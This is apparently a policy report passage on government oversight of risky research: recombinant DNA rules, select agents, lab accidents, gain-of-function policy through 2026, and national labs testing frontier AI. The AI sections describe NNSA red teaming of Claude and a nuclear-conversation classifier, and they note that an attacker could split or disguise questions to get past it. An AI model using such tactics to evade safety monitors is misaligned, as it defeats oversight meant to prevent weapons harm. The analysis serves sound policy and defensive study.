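The strict rule for animal viruses reflected a fear that a common, easily spread bacterium could carry a virus to people who would never otherwise encounter it. If a scientist put the DNA of a tumor virus into *E. coli* and some of the bacteria got into a person's gut, the viral DNA might escape from the bacteria into the person's cells and start an infection.

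Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin, scientists at NIH's institute for infectious diseases, led a team that tested this with polyoma, a mouse virus that causes tumors in newborn rodents. Polyoma suited the test because a tiny amount will infect a mouse, which then makes antibodies that a blood test can detect, so the team had a good chance of noticing even a rare infection. The virus also does not appear to infect people. The team worked in a P4 laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland, the former center of the American biological weapons program.

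They first needed to know how infectious polyoma DNA was without bacteria. Israel, Chan and colleagues (1979), in *Biological activity of polyoma viral DNA in mice and hamsters*, found that injected viral DNA was 10,000 to 100,000 times less efficient at infecting mice than the whole virus, though a thousandth of a microgram or less was still typically enough to infect a mouse. Mice that ate microgram quantities, at least a thousand times as much, did not become infected.

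The team then used a plasmid to clone the complete polyoma genome in a crippled strain of *E. coli*. They fed the live bacteria to some mice and injected them into others. None of the mice became infected. The team published this result in *Science* in March 1979.

A second paper in the same issue reported mixed results using lambda, a virus that infects bacteria, as the carrier. Lambda with one copy of the polyoma genome did not infect mice, but lambda with two copies joined end to end infected some of them when the team injected it. The difference arises because the polyoma genome is a ring, which scientists have to cut open to insert into a carrier. A single copy is then stuck in the carrier's DNA with its two ends apart. Two joined copies contain one unbroken genome, which a mouse cell can cut out and close into a working ring.

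Taking both papers together, the team concluded that cloning polyoma DNA in *E. coli* made it many orders of magnitude less infectious than the virus.

### The dispute over the result

Barbara Rosenberg and Lee Simon replied in *Nature* that December, asking whether the experiments had assessed all the risks. Other critics, including a dissenter on NIH's own advisory committee, thought the polyoma results suggested danger.

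How to interpret the lambda result depends largely on the comparison. The team compared the clone with polyoma itself, and a scientist who already handles the virus in the laboratory would be safer handling the clone. But ordinary *E. coli* and ordinary lambda do not give mice polyoma at all, so the experiment also showed that recombinant DNA could create a new route of infection, if only by injection. Both readings are correct, but the team's is more useful for deciding how much containment a virologist needs, because the rules had treated the clone as more dangerous than the virus, requiring P4 conditions for polyoma DNA in *E. coli* but only P2 for the whole virus.

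Critics also objected that the team had tested one virus in one kind of animal. But polyoma in mice was close to the most sensitive test available, so a failure to infect was stronger evidence than it would have been with a virus that was harder to catch or detect. That is a good reply for viral infection, but a working group at Asilomar had listed two other ways in which DNA from animals or plants could do harm. It might cause the bacteria to make something toxic, or help them spread or cause disease. Feeding polyoma clones to mice could not settle either question.

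The most serious accusation was that NIH scientists chose weakened bacteria for the test for political reasons. Susan Wright, a historian of science at the University of Michigan, found the transcript of a 1976 meeting at which they planned the test. Grist quotes one participant admitting that using known pathogens would make more scientific sense but would take them "politically in the wrong direction". Another called the problem "molecular politics, not molecular biology".

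These remarks are damaging, because a test that looks for danger should start with the conditions most likely to produce it. Stuart Levy's finding that the supposedly disabled strains survived in people at higher levels than scientists had predicted also supported the critics. In the experiment's defense, NIH's guidelines required crippled bacteria for animal virus DNA even at P4, so other scientists would be using the same bacteria. The experiment was therefore a fair test of the work the rules allowed, though a poor one of the worst that could happen.

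The team published the lambda infections in *Science*, so Grist's article goes too far when it says that the disturbing results never appeared in a major journal. Publication also allowed Rosenberg and Simon to argue about the infections. *Science* published the team's follow-up tests for tumors in hamsters that September. Anyone could look up what had happened, which was not true of Castle Bravo.

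### Loosening the rules

NIH had begun to relax its rules before the polyoma papers came out. At a 1977 conference in Falmouth, Massachusetts, specialists concluded that *E. coli* K-12 was very unlikely to become a dangerous gut pathogen. The revised guidelines that took effect in January 1979 eased the requirements for *E. coli* experiments after none had caused harm, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*. The polyoma experiment then added a direct test to the expert opinion and the clean safety record, and people who wanted looser rules cited it for years.

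In September 1979 the advisory committee voted to exempt most K-12 work from the guidelines, without requiring researchers to register it with a local committee. Opponents said NIH's risk studies were unfinished and did not support the exemption. In particular, nobody had tested whether the disabled strains could pass their genes to the anaerobes that make up most of the bacteria in the human gut. In December, Berg (1979) wrote to Fredrickson that the scientists at Asilomar had always expected the rules to change as views of the risk changed. Fredrickson compromised in January 1980, allowing most of the work at the lowest level of physical containment but keeping local registration.

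Later experience supports the people who wanted to relax the restrictions. According to the National Library of Medicine's history, three decades of recombinant DNA research had not accidentally produced a new epidemic pathogen. That outcome doesn't make the 1979 evidence any stronger, and speakers at an NIH press conference that year badly overstated it if, as Grist reports, they described the research as "perfectly safe".

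LeRoy Walters, a bioethicist who served three terms on the advisory committee, estimates in his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that Asilomar and the committee set the field back by two or three years at most. He thinks the starting rules were defensible, and that the larger mistake was issuing them in 1976 without a clear procedure for revising them. Without one, proposals to change the rules could look like attempts to break them.

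### NIH as funder, rule-maker and tester

The biochemist Erwin Chargaff objected at the time that NIH could not regulate research it was also funding. NIH's conflict of interest went beyond funding, since Rowe sat on the committee that wrote the 1976 guidelines and then led the experiment that helped to relax them.

Walters accepts that there are good theoretical reasons to separate funding from oversight, but argues that combining them at NIH worked reasonably well. The committee met in public and published a great deal, and Fredrickson let it reach its own conclusions. In 1978 Joseph Califano, the Secretary of Health, Education, and Welfare, expanded it to include more people from outside science, and Ray Thornton, a former congressman, later became its chairman. Walters served on the committee he is defending, but the public record supports him on openness. It is less reassuring about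 independence, given what the scientists said to one another in 1976. NIH has kept both roles, and The Intercept (2022) reported that its oversight arm had a reputation for timidity, a problem that matters more for the later rules on dangerous pathogens.

NIH's power came almost entirely from its grants. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, tried to treat two patients abroad with recombinant DNA without authorization, and NIH penalized him through his existing grants and his applications for new ones. It had no comparable power over scientists whose employers paid for all their research. Members of Congress introduced at least twelve bills between 1976 and 1979 to put NIH's guidelines into law, but none passed. Other federal agencies agreed to apply the guidelines to the research they funded (Congressional Research Service, 1982).

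Companies such as Genentech and Eli Lilly submitted proposals to the committee voluntarily, and its members had to decide whether to close their meetings to protect trade secrets. According to the National Library of Medicine's history, federal agencies used their regulatory powers to make private laboratories comply. That is hard to reconcile with the Congressional Research Service's account, written at the time, or with Walters's memory of voluntary review. Companies had reasons to cooperate even if no agency forced them to, since the public was frightened and Congress was considering stricter controls.

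Frontier AI companies pay for their own research, so an agency in NIH's position would have little funding to withhold from them. But the government could still run its own risk experiments on AI, as it did with recombinant DNA. A government laboratory with a secure facility can test a feared danger that no company or university has much reason to test, and the results may show that the rules are too strict. An AI company has less reason to help with testing if it expects the results only to add restrictions.

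Even then, the result would not stay useful for as long. Laboratories all over the world used K-12, and the strain changed little from year to year, so a 1979 finding about it was still useful in 1985. AI companies replace their models every few months with more capable ones, so a government laboratory would have to repeat its experiment.

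## Dangerous pathogen research: review rules and accidents in government laboratories

The NIH guidelines of 1976 guarded against organisms that might turn out to be dangerous. Anthrax and smallpox are already known to kill people, so a mistake in studying them can do harm at once. In the United States, federal law restricts who may hold certain organisms, and the conditions on federal grants restrict experiments that could make an organism more dangerous, often called gain-of-function research. Government laboratories must follow both sets of rules, and several of the most serious failures of the past 25 years happened in these laboratories.

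### The anthrax letters

In September and October 2001, someone mailed anthrax spores to news organizations and to two US senators, Tom Daschle and Patrick Leahy. The spores infected 22 people and killed five. The attack came to light in early October, when doctors in Florida diagnosed anthrax in Robert Stevens, a photo editor at a tabloid publisher.

The FBI spent years investigating Steven Hatfill, who had worked at the Army's infectious disease laboratory at Fort Detrick, over the 2001 anthrax letters. He sued, and in 2008 the government settled for about $5.8 million. By then investigators had turned to Bruce Ivins, an anthrax vaccine researcher at the same laboratory, who killed himself that July as prosecutors prepared to charge him. The Justice Department closed the case in 2010, concluding that Ivins had acted alone.

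The scientific part of the case depended on a flask of spores that Ivins kept. Investigators had collected more than 1,000 samples of the same strain from laboratories that held it. Eight shared four genetic variants with the spores in the letters, and the FBI traced all eight to the flask. The FBI asked the National Academies to review the science, and in 2011 a National Academies committee found the evidence consistent with the flask as the source but weaker than the Justice Department had claimed. The same variants might have arisen independently elsewhere, and the committee concluded that science alone could not establish where the spores in the letters came from. It did not review the rest of the evidence, such as Ivins's unexplained late nights in the laboratory, and took no position on his guilt.

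If the FBI was right, a scientist with authorized access to a secure government laboratory carried out the deadliest biological attack in American history. Klaus Fuchs also had authorized access at Los Alamos.

### The select agent rules

Before the attack, the government regulated shipments of dangerous organisms, but a laboratory that only held them did not have to tell anyone. In 2002 Congress ordered the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the parent department of NIH, to regulate possession as well. The regulated organisms and toxins are called select agents. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which is part of HHS, runs the program jointly with the Department of Agriculture.

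A laboratory that wants to hold a select agent must register, write safety and security plans, and admit inspectors. Its staff must pass background checks. In 2023, 226 organizations and 8,599 people were registered, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025). The rules apply to private laboratories too, and the HHS inspector general can fine violators.

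Registered laboratories could still keep poor records. In 2009 Fort Detrick suspended most of its work to count its stocks and found more than 9,000 vials that were not listed in its database. In 2012 the select agent program put the most dangerous agents, including anthrax, in a stricter tier, with continuing checks on the reliability of the people who handle them.

A list is also slow to change. CDC did not add SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, because the extra reporting and inspections would have slowed testing and vaccine development. The law lets CDC waive the rules in an emergency for only 60 days. *Public Health Preparedness* (2023), a report by Congress's auditors at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes how CDC learned of one gap. In April 2021 an official at a research institution voluntarily told the program about planned experiments that could have enhanced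 SARS-CoV-2. That November, CDC added certain hybrids of SARS-CoV-2 and the older SARS virus to the list. But the new rule did not cover a hybrid of two SARS-CoV-2 strains that Boston University researchers reported making in 2022.

### Accidents in 2014 and 2015

In June 2014, a CDC bioterrorism laboratory in Atlanta sent anthrax samples to two other CDC laboratories after treating them with a method that did not reliably kill the spores. The recipients thought the samples were harmless and did not take the precautions live anthrax requires. About a week later, a worker noticed bacteria growing on a plate left in an incubator. CDC said as many as 84 employees might have been exposed, though none fell ill.

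While investigating, CDC's leaders learned of another accident. The agency's influenza laboratory had sent Department of Agriculture researchers a mild bird flu virus contaminated with the much deadlier H5N1. The researchers discovered the contamination when their chickens died. They told the influenza laboratory in May, but CDC's director, Tom Frieden, did not hear about it until July. He closed the two CDC laboratories where the accidents happened and stopped transfers out of the agency's high-containment laboratories. CDC later created a senior post for laboratory safety.

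On July 1, 2014, employees of a Food and Drug Administration laboratory on the NIH campus found 327 old vials in boxes while clearing out a cold room. Six had smallpox labels, and CDC grew live virus from two of those. Under an international agreement, only one laboratory in Atlanta and one in Russia may keep smallpox. NIH then searched its other buildings and found more forgotten select agents. The White House asked federal laboratories to check their stocks. CDC destroyed the smallpox in 2015.

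In May 2015, a Maryland company found live spores in an anthrax sample that the Army's Dugway Proving Ground in Utah had supplied as dead. The GAO later found that Dugway had made the same mistake in 575 shipments to 194 laboratories and contractors around the world between 2004 and 2015. When the Pentagon tested the 33 batches still in Dugway's stock, 17 contained live spores. Nobody is known to have fallen ill, but 22 people at an American air base in South Korea received precautionary treatment.

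The Pentagon's reviewers blamed the lack of any agreed standard for killing spores and checking that they were dead. Army investigators were harsher, criticizing complacency at Dugway and naming 12 people whom the Army could hold responsible, including a general who had commanded the site. The Pentagon halted production and shipment of the material and put the Army's surgeon general in charge of safety. In 2017 the select agent program began requiring laboratories to prove that their methods of killing an agent worked.

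### Visible accidents and poor self-policing

Supporters of concentrating dangerous work in licensed laboratories can point out that after the accidents, the government knew which laboratory was responsible, investigators could get in, and the rules changed. Regulators can also use licensing to stop work before anyone gets hurt. In July 2019, the CDC suspended select agent research at Fort Detrick after inspectors found problems with how the laboratory decontaminated its wastewater. Full operations did not resume until the following spring.

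The record on finding mistakes is much worse. Inspectors discovered none of the four failures of 2014 and 2015. CDC staff learned that their anthrax was live when bacteria grew on a plate kept longer than planned, and people clearing a room found smallpox that had been there for decades. Dugway was a registered site throughout the years it shipped live spores, but a customer discovered the problem.

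CDC also had a conflict of interest because it held select agents in its own laboratories while helping to run the program that licensed them. The Department of Agriculture inspects CDC's laboratories to reduce this conflict, but GAO concluded in 2017 that the program was not structurally separate from all the laboratories it oversaw. GAO reports that CDC has since carried out that year's recommendations.

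None of this proves that government laboratories are more careless than others. According to the Congressional Research Service, no single body collects reports of laboratory accidents, so nobody can compare the rates. Government laboratories may look worse partly because they get more scrutiny. Texas A&M University, which also held a select agent registration, did not report a worker's infection in 2006 until an activist group asked for its records. HHS may not know that a private laboratory exists if it has no select agents.

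On this evidence, licensing works well for correcting mistakes but poorly for finding them. The contaminated flu virus and Dugway's live anthrax were discovered because someone at another laboratory used the material. A government AI laboratory that kept its models and results to itself would lose that check.

### From bird flu to the 2017 framework

The rules on grants grew out of a dispute over H5N1. The virus killed about 60 percent of the people known to have caught it from birds, but it did not spread easily from person to person. In 2011, two teams with NIH funding altered it so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which stand in for people in flu research. Supporters said the work showed which natural mutations to watch for. Critics feared that an accident could start a pandemic.

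Scientists still disagree about the benefits. Seven of the eight experts interviewed for GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026) said such experiments had advanced knowledge of pathogens, but the eight split evenly on whether the experiments had helped produce vaccines or treatments. Nearly all agreed that there were risks. None of the literature GAO reviewed identified an outbreak that had definitely come from this research, though one expert was convinced that it had caused COVID-19.

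In 2012 and 2014, the government issued policies on "dual use research of concern", meaning legitimate research whose results someone could directly misuse to cause serious harm. The policies covered certain experiments with 15 select agents. Researchers had to flag the work, a committee at their institution assessed the risk and wrote a plan to reduce it, and the funding agency had to approve the plan.

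In October 2014, soon after the accidents at CDC and NIH and with the bird flu dispute still unresolved, the White House paused funding for some experiments. The pause covered work that researchers expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses spread more easily or cause worse disease. NIH identified 21 affected projects. The pause ended in December 2017, when HHS adopted a framework for reviewing proposals involving "enhanced potential pandemic pathogens". These were pathogens already likely to spread widely and kill many people, which an experiment had made more transmissible or virulent. No other department set up a review of this kind.

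### How a proposal reached review, and how it could miss it

A proposal to NIH went through these steps:

1. Outside scientists judged its scientific merit.
2. If NIH was considering funding it, a program officer at the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), the part of NIH that funded most of this research, looked for work that might fall under the framework.
3. A NIAID committee decided whether the work was "reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use an enhanced pathogen. If so, the researcher could change the proposal, drop that part of it or go on to departmental review.
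4. A group of HHS officials weighed the risks against the benefits, asked whether a safer method would do, and judged whether the laboratory could cope with an accident.
5. The group made a recommendation, and NIAID decided whether to fund the work and on what conditions.

The HHS group could review only what a funding agency sent it, so if NIAID's staff wrongly decided not to refer a proposal, nobody at the department would see it. GAO found that HHS had never defined "reasonably anticipated". One expert told GAO that some people might take the phrase to mean "more likely than not" and others "certain". NIH officials thought the criteria were clear enough, but NIAID had written its own guidance, which advised staff to refer a proposal when in doubt.

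A proposal could also fall outside the definitions. The framework excluded natural pathogens, surveillance and vaccine development. EcoHealth Alliance, a nonprofit, had a grant to study bat coronaviruses with the Wuhan Institute of Virology. NIH did not refer the grant for review because nobody had shown that those viruses infected people, but it required EcoHealth to report immediately if its altered viruses grew much faster than the originals. In 2021 NIH told Congress that EcoHealth had failed to do so, which EcoHealth disputed. NIH also said that the viruses in the experiments were too distantly related to SARS-CoV-2 to have become it.

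Privately funded research was also exempt from the review, because the framework covered only applications for HHS funding. The consulting firm Gryphon Scientific estimated in 2023 that about a quarter of American research on human pathogens took place in the private sector.

The group reviewed three projects by September 2022 and a fourth in 2024, all involving NIAID. Two bird flu projects from before the pause went ahead with changes. Accounts differ about the third, from 2019. GAO reported that the group found it acceptable with extra precautions and that NIH funded a version without the enhanced pathogens. But ASPR's *Research Reviews*, a page by the HHS office that coordinated the reviews, says the group found the enhanced-pathogen part unacceptable as proposed. NIAID did not fund any part of the fourth project.

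Four projects in seven years could mean that this research was rare, that researchers avoided it, or that NIAID referred too few projects. Outsiders could not tell which, because HHS did not publish the reviewers' qualifications or explain how they applied their criteria. Officials said staff had received threats. Although GAO accepted that some secrecy was necessary, it concluded in 2023 that the framework fell short on transparency and the ability to perform reviews. It asked HHS to define "reasonably anticipated" and to say more about the process, but HHS had done neither by December 2025.

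The auditors did not fault the framework's independence. That seems too lenient, because NIAID decided which proposals to refer and could reject the group's advice about work it wanted to fund.

### The 2025 order and the 2026 ban

In May 2024, the White House issued a single policy to replace the dual-use rules and the 2017 framework, due to take effect a year later. The day before it did, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, the White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025). He ordered agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", to end funding for it in China and other countries of concern, and to revise or replace the 2024 policy within 120 days. He also asked for a strategy on research without federal funding, which the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and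 Laboratory Biosafety* identified as new. *Executive Order on Safety and Security in Biological Research Holds Promise*, from the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, welcomed some of the steps but warned that the order threatened research essential for preparing for pandemics.

NIH suspended funding for dangerous pathogen research in June 2025. The government issued the replacement policy, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), on July 20, 2026, more than ten months late. It bans federal funding for work that is sufficiently likely to produce any of seven outcomes and could seriously harm society. The outcomes include making an organism spread more easily and recreating an extinct one. Research that only might produce such an outcome needs a review first.

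| | 2017 framework | 2026 policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Organisms | Potential pandemic pathogens | Any biological agent |
| Who must flag the work | The funding agency | The researcher, in writing, with checks by the institution and the agency |
| Who reviews it | HHS officials, names undisclosed | One review body for the whole government, with public names |
| Force of the review | Advice to the funding agency | Advice to the funding agency, which may not fund banned work |
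| Check on work that nobody flagged | None by the HHS group | The review body may audit up to 25 percent of negative declarations a year |
| Penalty for violations | Ordinary grant penalties | Loss of funding and up to five years' ineligibility |

The audits are the most useful change, since the old HHS group had no way to look for proposals that NIAID had missed. The policy also defines "potential" to mean that experts would generally expect the outcome with "a non-trivial likelihood". That is clearer than "reasonably anticipated", but someone still has to predict the result of an experiment that nobody has done. AI developers face a similar difficulty when they try to predict a model's abilities before training it.

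ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* describes the policy as a single clear standard that replaces several subjective policies, but many scientists disagree. According to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long argued for stricter oversight, thinks the policy could prove too loose or too strict in practice. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, believes its purpose is to discourage infectious disease research in general. Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) reports fears that the limits will leave the country less ready for an outbreak.

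Some evidence supports the complaint that the rules reach too far. 虎嗅网 reports that 40 projects NIH suspended in 2025 were still on hold in September 2026, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The policy also leaves gaps. Institutions without federal funding need not comply, and the U.S. Government acknowledges that only Congress can extend the ban to everyone. The ban also generally does not cover purely computational work, even the use of software to design new organisms.

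The new system was still incomplete in early December 2026. Agencies had until October 18 to create the review body and until November 17 to issue guidance, and institutions have until mid-January to set up their own committees. The Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR) says that a federally funded research and development center will administer the review body and that details will come later. The suspension continues until the reviews and guidance are in place.

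### The case for an independent agency

The review body will be more independent than the old HHS group, because its members must have no conflicts of interest and an outside contractor will run it. But the funding agencies are setting it up, and its advice doesn't bind them. The U.S. Senate's *Risky Research Review Act* (2025), which the Homeland Security committee has approved, would create a stronger body. Its Life Sciences Research Security Board would vote on whether an agency could fund a high-risk project.

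NIH wants to widen its own role. Its *Request for Comment* (August 2026) proposes replacing the successors to its 1976 guidelines with a policy covering all biohazards, and requiring institutions to report every incident at the two highest containment levels. But institutions would report to the agency that funds their research, and laboratories without NIH support would still be outside the system.

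Some biosafety specialists would prefer a separate agency with authority over every high-risk laboratory, regardless of who funds the laboratory. The agency could license laboratories, investigate accidents and collect the reports that now go to different places or to nobody. Congress made a similar change for civilian reactors in 1974, when it took their regulation away from the Atomic Energy Commission. Since 2009, GAO has asked for a single body with a more modest role, evaluating the country's high-containment laboratories as a whole. The White House rejected the idea, and GAO reports that nobody had acted on it by December 2025.

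Universities already deal with several overlapping sets of rules, and another agency could add delay or push research abroad. It would also need to hire specialists, many of whom work for the agencies and laboratories it would regulate. These are reasonable objections, but they are better reasons to merge the existing programs than to leave them where they are. Moving grant decisions to an independent board would not be enough, because the board would judge proposals before the work began. It would not have discovered Dugway's live anthrax, which would have required outside testing of the laboratory's shipments.

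## US national laboratories as testers and users of frontier AI

The Energy Department's national laboratories took over the Atomic Energy Commission's nuclear secrets along with its weapons program, so they can test AI models for nuclear risks that AI companies cannot fully test for themselves. The laboratories are also large customers of those companies, and their scientists use commercial models for research that includes work on nuclear weapons. In November 2025, President Trump made the use of AI in science a national program.

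### Testing for nuclear knowledge

A company can test its model with questions from textbooks and declassified papers, but it has trouble judging answers that go beyond those sources. Testers without a security clearance can't tell whether such an answer is accurate classified information or a mistake, and testers who have a clearance aren't allowed to explain the difference to colleagues who don't. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, cites the sensitivity of nuclear information as its reason for working with the NNSA.

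The NNSA began assessing Claude in April 2024. Its staff spent a year red teaming the models in a secure environment, acting as attackers to try to draw out dangerous information. In October 2024, President Biden called on the Energy Department and other agencies to run AI safety tests in classified settings, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024).

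Once NNSA staff were asking the questions, the testers could recognize a dangerous answer, but they could share only part of what they learned. When Anthropic described the work in August 2025, it did not say how much its models had helped the testers.

### The agreement between Commerce and Energy

In the summer of 2024 the Commerce and Energy departments agreed on who would test AI models for which dangers. The Department of Energy's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2024) with Commerce divides the work like this:

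| Danger | Unclassified tests | Classified tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Energy leads | Energy leads |
| Chemical and biological weapons | Commerce leads, Energy also tests | Energy |
| Cyberattacks, autonomy and loss of control | Commerce leads | Neither department |

Energy's tests can happen before or after a company deploys a model. Commerce, acting through what is now CAISI, negotiates with companies for access on behalf of both departments. Energy offers time on its supercomputers and classified cloud systems, and can brief Commerce staff on secret findings if they have clearances and a need to know. The Department of Energy's October announcement of the agreement, *DOE and Commerce Department Sign Memorandum of Understanding* (2024), named classified tests for chemical and biological risks as a main focus. In November, Commerce's AI testers formed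 a taskforce that also included the Defense and Homeland Security departments, the National Security Agency and NIH (Department of Energy, 2024).

This division was sensible because it put the secret tests in the places that already held the secret information and gave companies one office to negotiate with. But the agreement between the departments has no legal force and provides no money. It runs until August 2029, though either side can leave with 30 days' notice. It does not require companies to hand over models, although a bill in Congress would put an Energy Department testing program into law.

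### The nuclear classifier

Red teaming can show what a model would tell an attacker, but its developer also needs to know whether anyone is trying to get that information. In August 2025 Anthropic announced that it had built a classifier with the NNSA and the national laboratories. The classifier is an AI system that sorts conversations with Claude, much as a spam filter sorts email, and labels those about nuclear subjects as worrying or harmless.

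Neither side could simply show the other what it had. The NNSA had to protect classified information, and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations. They worked around this in four steps:

1. The NNSA used its red teaming to write a list of signs that distinguish weapons development from talk about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It kept the list at a level of secrecy that allowed Anthropic to see it.
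2. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier.
3. Starting from example prompts that the NNSA supplied, Anthropic generated artificial test prompts, some harmful and some benign. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the number at more than 300.
4. Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked whether the labels were right. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier and repeated the cycle.

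In the test Anthropic reported, the classifier caught 94.8 percent of harmful prompts and flagged no benign ones. It labeled 96.2 percent of all prompts correctly.

Anthropic then tried the classifier on a share of real Claude traffic. It caught harmful prompts from some of the company's own red teamers, who did not know it was running. It also wrongly flagged conversations about nuclear weapons prompted by events in the Middle East. Another Anthropic tool summarized several flagged conversations together, and with that extra context it correctly classified the nuclear weapons conversations as harmless.

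### What the test figures leave open

The absence of false alarms in the test is only limited evidence that the classifier rarely flags benign prompts. All its errors were missed harmful prompts. It missed 5.2 percent of the harmful prompts and misclassified 3.8 percent of all prompts, so about 73 percent of the prompts must have been harmful. If there were 300 prompts in total, only about 80 were benign. A classifier with a true false-alarm rate of nearly 4 percent would still raise no false alarms on 80 benign prompts about one time in twenty.

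Even a much lower false-positive rate could produce far more false alarms than correct ones, because hardly anyone who asks Claude about nuclear physics is building a bomb. Suppose 100,000 conversations touch on nuclear subjects and ten are real attempts to get help with a weapon. A classifier that caught 95 percent of the attempts and wrongly flagged 1 percent of the other conversations would produce nine or ten correct alarms and about 1,000 false ones. A person or another tool would have to sort through them all. Anthropic's second tool does some of that sorting, and the company reports that the two work better together.

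The detection rate mostly measured how well the classifier had learned the NNSA's idea of a suspicious conversation, because Anthropic built the classifier from the agency's list and tested it on prompts derived from the agency's examples. A determined attacker might split a question into innocent-looking pieces or disguise it. Nobody can tell from real traffic how often that would work, because the attempts that the classifier missed are unknown.

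Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, calls Anthropic's promise that Claude won't help anyone build a nuclear weapon "security theater". She argues that a model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, the classifier has nothing to protect.

People can work out secret ideas without seeing secret documents. The Atomic Energy Commission's "born secret" rule existed because private scientists might do this, and a model that is good enough at physics might do it too, even though it can't recite documents it has never seen. A model could also help by collecting scattered public facts and correcting a user's mistakes. The NNSA is in a position to determine whether Claude could do either well enough to matter, but outsiders have only Anthropic's general description of the tests.

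### The ban on Anthropic

In early 2026, the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to drop its ban on using the model for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. The order could also have ended nuclear-related tests of Claude, which were unrelated to the dispute, because testers have to run a model to test it.

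An NNSA spokesperson told Exchange Monitor that the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and all its uses of the company's technology (Salem, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*, 2026). On March 26, federal judge Rita Lin paused President Trump's ban on Anthropic's AI tool (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*, 2026). The General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing, then restored Anthropic's products to their earlier status (GSA, 2026). SiliconANGLE reported that the court later ruled for Anthropic. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the official record behind the government's actions as "slim".

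It is not publicly clear whether the NNSA interrupted its testing of Claude, whether the testing was going on in late 2026, or which other companies' models, if any, the agency tests. Anthropic said in 2025 that it would share its method with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that other developers could build similar classifiers with the NNSA.

The government put this voluntary testing arrangement at risk over a contract for something else, whereas people who worry about voluntary testing usually expect the company to withdraw when the results become inconvenient. Congress could guard against such disputes disrupting testing by giving the testers a legal basis and a budget that do not depend on whether the government is buying the company's products.

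### Security testing at Oak Ridge

Some testing at the laboratories does not depend on nuclear secrets. Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee has a Center for AI Security Research, which studies how attackers could make AI systems fail. GovCIO Media & Research's *DOE Accelerates AI Research to Defend Critical Infrastructure* describes two of the center's tools. Researchers use Lantern to examine attacks on AI models quickly and interactively. The center designed Photon to evaluate large numbers of models, such as those inside automated systems that protect infrastructure.

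The center's director, Edmon Begoli, said that people can take many months to assess a system, while an agency may need to start using it within one. His solution is to automate much of the evaluation and run it on the laboratory's supercomputers. The center is working with the Department of Homeland Security, the Air Force Research Laboratory and DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, to spread these methods across government.

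Oak Ridge mainly tests whether an enemy could fool an AI system that the government relies on, while the NNSA tests whether an AI system could help an enemy. A good result at Oak Ridge is therefore little help in deciding whether a company should release a model to the public. Both struggle to test quickly, but classified tests are harder to speed up because only people with security clearances can write the questions and check the answers.

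### The Genesis Mission

President Trump's executive order *Launching the Genesis Mission* (November 24, 2025) directed the Energy Department to build a shared AI system for American science. Trump compared the effort to the Manhattan Project. The department aims to double the country's scientific productivity within a decade.

The order calls this system the American Science and Security Platform. It would combine the laboratories' supercomputers and secure cloud computing with the government's scientific data. Researchers would use the platform to train models for particular sciences and to run AI agents that test hypotheses and automate research. Some of the agents would direct experiments in robotic laboratories.

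Trump gave the department 60 days to propose at least 20 scientific challenges, 90 to identify the computers it could use, and 120 to choose the initial data and models. It had 240 days to review the laboratories' robotic facilities and 270, until August 21, 2026, to try to demonstrate the platform on at least one challenge. Darío Gil, the under secretary who runs the mission, said the teams were on track and promised an early version within the year, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year* (2026).

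The companies joined quickly. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (December 2025) lists model developers including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, along with Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and the chipmakers NVIDIA, AMD and Intel.

Funding grew just as fast. Zhang (2025) reported $320 million in awards in December 2025, largely to national laboratories. Argonne National Laboratory received $30 million of this for a group that will build "self-improving" scientific models. CSIS explains that such a model helps design experiments, and scientists use the results to train it further. This differs from automated AI research because the experiments are in other sciences.

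In July 2026 the administration announced more than $5 billion in commitments to the Genesis Mission from over 15 federal agencies, according to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026). That is about 500 times CAISI's annual budget, though the commitments may cover several years. By November the mission had 297 research projects at 369 institutions, according to the Department of Energy's *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026). One project, led by Brookhaven National Laboratory, aims to simulate up to a billion electricity grid scenarios in a day. Gil's office is reportedly diverting other research funds to the mission, but Gil disputes this in an interview with Zhang, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (2026).

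The order's detailed security rules require the department to vet everyone who uses the platform and set cybersecurity standards for outside partners. The department must also settle who owns the inventions. But the order doesn't require anyone to test the companies' models for dangerous abilities, or to have an outside body examine models that the laboratories train themselves. The department must report each year on the platform's operations, users, scientific results and partnerships, but it doesn't have to report accidents or AI agents that misbehave.

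### Company models inside the weapons laboratories

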